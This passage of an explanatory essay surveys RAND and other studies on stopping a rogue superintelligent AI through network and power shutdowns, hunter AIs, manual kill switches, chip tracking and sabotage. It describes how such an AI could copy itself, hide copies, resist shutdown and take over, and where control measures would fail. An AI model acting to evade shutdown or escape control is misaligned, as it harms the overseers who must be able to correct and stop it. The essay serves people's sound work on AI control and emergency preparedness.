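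A partial shutdown could still slow a large machine's spread. Suppose the only connection left between two continents carried one megabit per second. Sending a terabyte of weights over it would take about three months, but a 10-kilobyte message would take less than a tenth of a second. The machine would struggle to copy itself to new places or split its computing between distant data centres, but its existing copies could still coordinate a plan.

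Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, told USA Today that the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works is to shut down the whole internet. Even that would not be a guarantee, because copies of the AI could keep running on the computers they were already on. People would then have to find and remove those copies without the internet to help them organise the work.

### Sending one AI after another

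Vermeer's last option is to release another AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. The other, called hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

People have tried something similar with simpler programs. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia spread through the same Windows flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, including a US Navy network. Welchia could not think or adapt, and its author had programmed it to remove itself later.

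A hunter/killer AI would have to be good at breaking into computers, able to defeat an intelligent opponent, and controllable by people. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that kept the hunter safe might also make it too weak to win. Without the restrictions, people might face two rogue AIs. Digital vermin would need less intelligence, but a built-in switch to turn them off afterwards would also give the rogue AI a way to stop them.

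Defenders would have a large advantage in computing power, because they could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal or rent what it used. This would help most if the rogue AI was still confined to scattered household devices, and less if it was much more capable than the defenders' AI, or if the defenders' AI was a copy of the same model and shared its goals. Governments could reduce the risk of shared goals by building the defenders' AI from a different model and testing it before any emergency.

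Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. He suggests using the hunter first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter that spreads through the internet can't reach its targets once the internet is down. Gruetzemacher would use AI tools mainly after containment, to remove the remaining copies of the rogue AI, because the tools may be too slow to stop a fast-moving emergency. His plan would require some connections that the hunter could use but the rogue AI couldn't.

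### What RAND concluded

Vermeer concludes that preventing a crisis is essential, because existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Vermeer also concludes that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because no single country's emergency measures are likely to be enough. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also recommends preparing emergency procedures in advance.

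The study covers only the worst case, but people sometimes cite it as if it had found that nobody could stop a rogue AI. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, although he thinks they are probably essential. He also assumed that a machine this threatening could survive without human maintenance, which no AI could do in 2026. He excluded missile strikes on power stations and high-powered microwave weapons because they would be hard to use worldwide.

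The study also leaves out attempts to deter, threaten or persuade the machine. A forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, proposes using kill switches as "democratic leverage" in a conflict with rogue agents of roughly human ability. Even a switch that only partly disabled such a machine might give it a reason to make a deal. But bargaining would not help much once the machine no longer needed anything that people could switch off.

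### Who would suffer more

A shutdown is worth ordering only if it hurts the machine more than it hurts people. People can't go without clean water for more than a few days, but a model stored on a disk can be restarted intact after a year. The longer a shutdown cuts off electricity or communications for everyone, therefore, the more it favours the machine. Shutting down AI chips hurts the machine more, because a large model can't run without them and people can manage without most of the services they provide. This advantage would shrink if hospitals and food suppliers could no longer work without AI.

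Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should use some measures only when the danger is roughly as great as the harm those measures would do. Officials would also have to consider how likely the measures were to work. Suppose, for illustration, that shutting down the world's networks and much of its power would kill 10 million people and have a 5% chance of stopping a machine that would otherwise kill a billion. If officials were certain the threat was real, the shutdown would save 50 million lives on average, five times as many as it would take. If they thought there was a 10% chance that the threat was real, it would save 5 million on average, half as many as it would take. They would have to put that chance at 20% or more for the shutdown to save at least as many lives as it took.

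Preparation would change this result. If stored food, spare generators and practice at working without the internet reduced the deaths from the shutdown to one million, officials would need to be only 2% sure. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument without numbers: leaders will be more willing to take drastic action if they know society can withstand it. He adds that a machine might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it believed people would carry out such a shutdown.

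The calculation leaves out the consequences of a failed shutdown. People would then have to fight the machine without the computers, telephones and electricity they needed. This is one of Vermeer's main objections to nuclear pulses, and it also applies to a long power cut.

### Acting while the copies are few

Optimists can reply that people could act before the machine had spread everywhere. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable machine escapes but before it builds up reserves, when it still relies on computers that people can identify. If ten copies doubled every four days, there would be more than 1,000 in less than four weeks. In the earlier example, searchers would have a 90% chance of finding every copy if they acted at the start, but almost no chance four weeks later.

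Early action depends on early detection, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to act on the first signs of trouble among its agents. A superintelligence might also hide copies before it did anything suspicious. Companies that rent out computers could still gain time by slowing the copying. They could check their customers' identities and limit how fast data leaves the computers that store a model's weights.

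Knowing where the chips are would help even if detection came late. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips or inspecting data centres, but they find that nobody has yet built a working prototype of a chip that can securely report its own location. They consider shutting down a rogue AI relatively simple if it is confined to data centres, but don't know whether anybody could do it once the AI has spread widely to personal computers.

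Tracking would become harder over time. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Smuggled chips could go unregistered, and more efficient models could run in data centres too small for governments to inspect. One of their proposals is to stop making new AI chips. Rival countries could check that production had stopped because only a few dozen advanced factories make the chips, but governments would have to agree to give up a very profitable industry.

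### Defences that don't depend on outwitting the machine

Some security measures rely on mathematical or physical limits, so greater intelligence would not be enough to defeat them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose building defences on such limits. One example is the one-time pad, in which the sender shifts each letter of a message by a separate random number that only the sender and recipient know. Somebody who intercepts four scrambled letters can't tell whether they mean STOP, WAIT or any other four-letter word, because different random numbers could turn any of these words into the same scrambled letters. If the numbers are truly random and nobody uses them twice, a superintelligence could only guess.

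A superintelligence could still steal the list of numbers or trick somebody into revealing it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to Vermeer and Heitzenrater, objects that humans have already defeated many of the safeguards the pair recommend. Stuxnet, for example, reached computers that had no outside connection. The reply also warns that improvements could take years, and that decision-makers may not act until it is too late. A machine might not have to break every defence, since killing 1% of the world's people could frighten the rest into obeying it.

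Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to take away the methods that are certain to work, so that the machine has to rely on slower and riskier ones, such as persuading several people who must all agree. Security wouldn't be perfect, but the machine would be more likely to fail or get caught. This is a reasonable aim against a machine that cares about being discovered, but it gives little protection once the machine is strong enough to act openly.

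The shutdown equipment is the defence most worth strengthening. Gruetzemacher recommends hand-operated switches at power stations that no computer can override, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their permission with a secret code. Installing a manual switch in every large data centre would be a far smaller job than protecting every factory, water supply and weapon in the world. The switches would not stop a machine already running elsewhere, but they would make the early, local measures much more dependable.

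### Sabotage before the machine is finished

Governments could also attack a dangerous project before it produced a superintelligence. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that if one country tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would secretly sabotage its training or, if necessary, destroy its data centres. They expected this threat to deter countries from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, and called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

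Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Progress towards superintelligence will probably come in many small steps, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the standoff would work only if the important decision-makers already believed in it, and that sabotage might not do enough damage. Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

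Sabotage might delay a project that needed months of computing in one enormous data centre. It would achieve less if the weights had already been copied elsewhere, and it could do harm if the threat of attack made companies hide their work from inspectors.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, share information about common dangers and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. These proposals might make war less likely, but they could make a rogue AI harder to stop. Mazarr suggests hiding, spreading out and duplicating AI facilities to protect them from foreign attack, which would also protect a rogue AI running inside them. Governments could reduce this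 risk by giving every protected facility a manual switch and telling emergency officials where it is.

### When stopping is likely, doubtful or too late

People could probably shut down a machine that was still in a few known data centres, if staff there could cut the power by hand and were willing to. They would also have to secure the backups, but they would not need to understand the machine or win an argument with it. Companies could meet these conditions for most of the largest models in 2026, because those models need so many specialised chips.

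A shutdown might not succeed if copies of the superintelligence were running in several countries, or in data centres that hospitals and power companies relied on. Governments would have to act together within days, and at least one might refuse because it distrusted the others or hoped to use the superintelligence for its own purposes. Copies on thousands of household devices would also be hard to remove, though a model small enough to run on them in 2026 would be far weaker than a superintelligence.

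A shutdown would come too late once the machine could run and defend its own power stations, chip factories and robots. Even without these, it might be impossible to stop if it controlled the people who could order a shutdown, or if so many lives depended on it that nobody would dare to switch it off. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control would require extreme sacrifices from those in which it would be impossible. He recommends identifying the impossible cases in advance and strengthening defences until people could regain control, even if that still required extreme sacrifices, though he is unsure which organisations could manage such an effort. In an emergency, officials might not know how many copies of the machine existed or what it controlled, so they could not be sure whether regaining control was possible.
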